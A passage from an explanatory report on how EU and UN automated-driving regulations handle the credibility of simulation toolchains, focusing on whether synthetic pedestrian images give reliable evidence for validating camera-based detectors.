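The authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. How strict the assessment is depends on the consequences for human safety and on how much the simulated results influence the driving system. A test meant to show that a car will not hit pedestrians would surely need the full assessment.

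Some provisions particularly affect generated images. The manufacturer has to store every version of the toolchain that produced data for the approval, and the output of any stochastic model must be exactly reproducible. A team that uses a diffusion model would therefore need to keep the model and the random seed for each image. The manufacturer also has to explain why it trusts what outside suppliers contribute to the toolchain, which would include a purchased library of human figures.

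The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches, where possible, to estimate the uncertainty that comes from the structure of the models. Comparing the two rendering pipelines of SynPeDS would show how much a result depends on the choice of renderer, but it would not reveal errors common to both.

The most demanding provision is that the validation scenarios must be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside the comparison. A manufacturer can make this plausible by choosing varied scenarios and understanding why simulated and real results differ. But it can't demonstrate this directly for dangerous scenes that have no real counterparts, so the claim remains partly a matter of judgement.

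The same regulation requires the manufacturer to show in yearly reports after approval that the system's safety on the road is consistent with its earlier assessment. The reports could reveal a simulator that was too easy, but they are a poor measure of missed pedestrians because they cover safety-related events, such as collisions that injure someone. If the detector misses a person who then steps back before being hit, the car may have no record that anyone was there.

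*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but left the part on credibility unchanged. Since 2022, a small-series scheme has let manufacturers register up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of a type per year in the EU. The amendment is a step towards removing this limit, starting with vehicles that park themselves.

It also adds tests for such vehicles. In one, the car must stop for the smallest vulnerable road user that the manufacturer says the system can detect. The test lists up to eight positions, for example behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. A manufacturer could recreate these positions in its simulator to obtain a small paired test. But even if the eight positions were a random sample and the car stopped in all of them, the real failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent at 95 percent confidence.

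### The UN rules in late 2026

The United Nations sets vehicle rules through its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. In November 2024 the forum endorsed guidelines on safety requirements, assessments and test methods for automated driving, according to *ADS* (2024), a page from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation. The page also records a July 2024 proposal to turn the guidelines into provisions on the credibility of a manufacturer's virtual tests. UN Regulation No. 171, available on EUR-Lex, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains for driver assistance systems, where the driver remains responsible.

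The forum approved rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they contain common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum passed identical rules in two votes because they belong to two international agreements with different members. One version is a global technical regulation, and the other is to become UN Regulation No. 185.

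Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the agreement of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The new rules give the safety case a central role. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft technical regulation as based on a structured argument with evidence, with no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. This suits evidence from simulation, because a manufacturer can explain what each test contributes. It also means that an assessor has to judge the transfer goal, since there is no universal pass mark.

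Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that would allow these tests to be virtual if they are within the toolchain's scope and capability. Virtual tests are convenient for dangerous scenes, but they are a weaker check if the assessor uses the manufacturer's own toolchain. For example, if the toolchain makes every street lamp too bright, the assessor's new night scenes will also be too easy.

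More detailed advice was still being prepared in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft intended to explain the requirements and the evidence for them, so that authorities in different countries apply the rules in the same way. Submission of a revised version was planned for September.

### Toolchain rules and camera images

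A toolchain can be accurate in one respect and poor in another. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test setup into six components: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localization, the vehicle's physical response, and the computer with its driving software. A simulator might predict braking distances to within a few centimetres and still render pedestrians that are much easier to detect than real ones. An overall comparison based on collisions might not reveal this if the detector detects every pedestrian in the validation scenarios.

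The EU regulation's provisions on credibility mention cameras only as one example of the sensor models that a manufacturer might validate. For images of pedestrians, they leave several important choices open:

| Topic | Rule for the toolchain | Open for camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | The manufacturer justifies it for the purpose of the test. | How far real and simulated miss rates may differ |
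| Metric | Detection rate is one option. | Whether the detector has to miss the same people in both |
| Part to validate | The manufacturer can validate single models, the sensor system or the integrated system. | Whether anyone has to test the camera model separately |
| Scenarios | They cover as much of the relevant ODD as possible. | Which clothes, poses and lighting to include |
| Independent check | The authority may carry out physical tests. | Whether these include matched images of people |

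The choice of metric matters most. The simulator in the 100-scene example would pass a comparison of detection rates. The regulation allows a manufacturer to report false confidence as well, and an authority could ask for it when judging whether the tolerance is acceptable. But a manufacturer that follows the regulation's own example and reports only detection rates may never notice the problem.

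ISO is preparing a standard for assessing virtual test environments and has registered the final draft. The standard covers purely virtual tests and may extend to setups that combine a simulation with real hardware or a whole vehicle. It expressly excludes validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor models, so a manufacturer that follows it will still need separate evidence that its detector responds to simulated camera images as it would to real ones.
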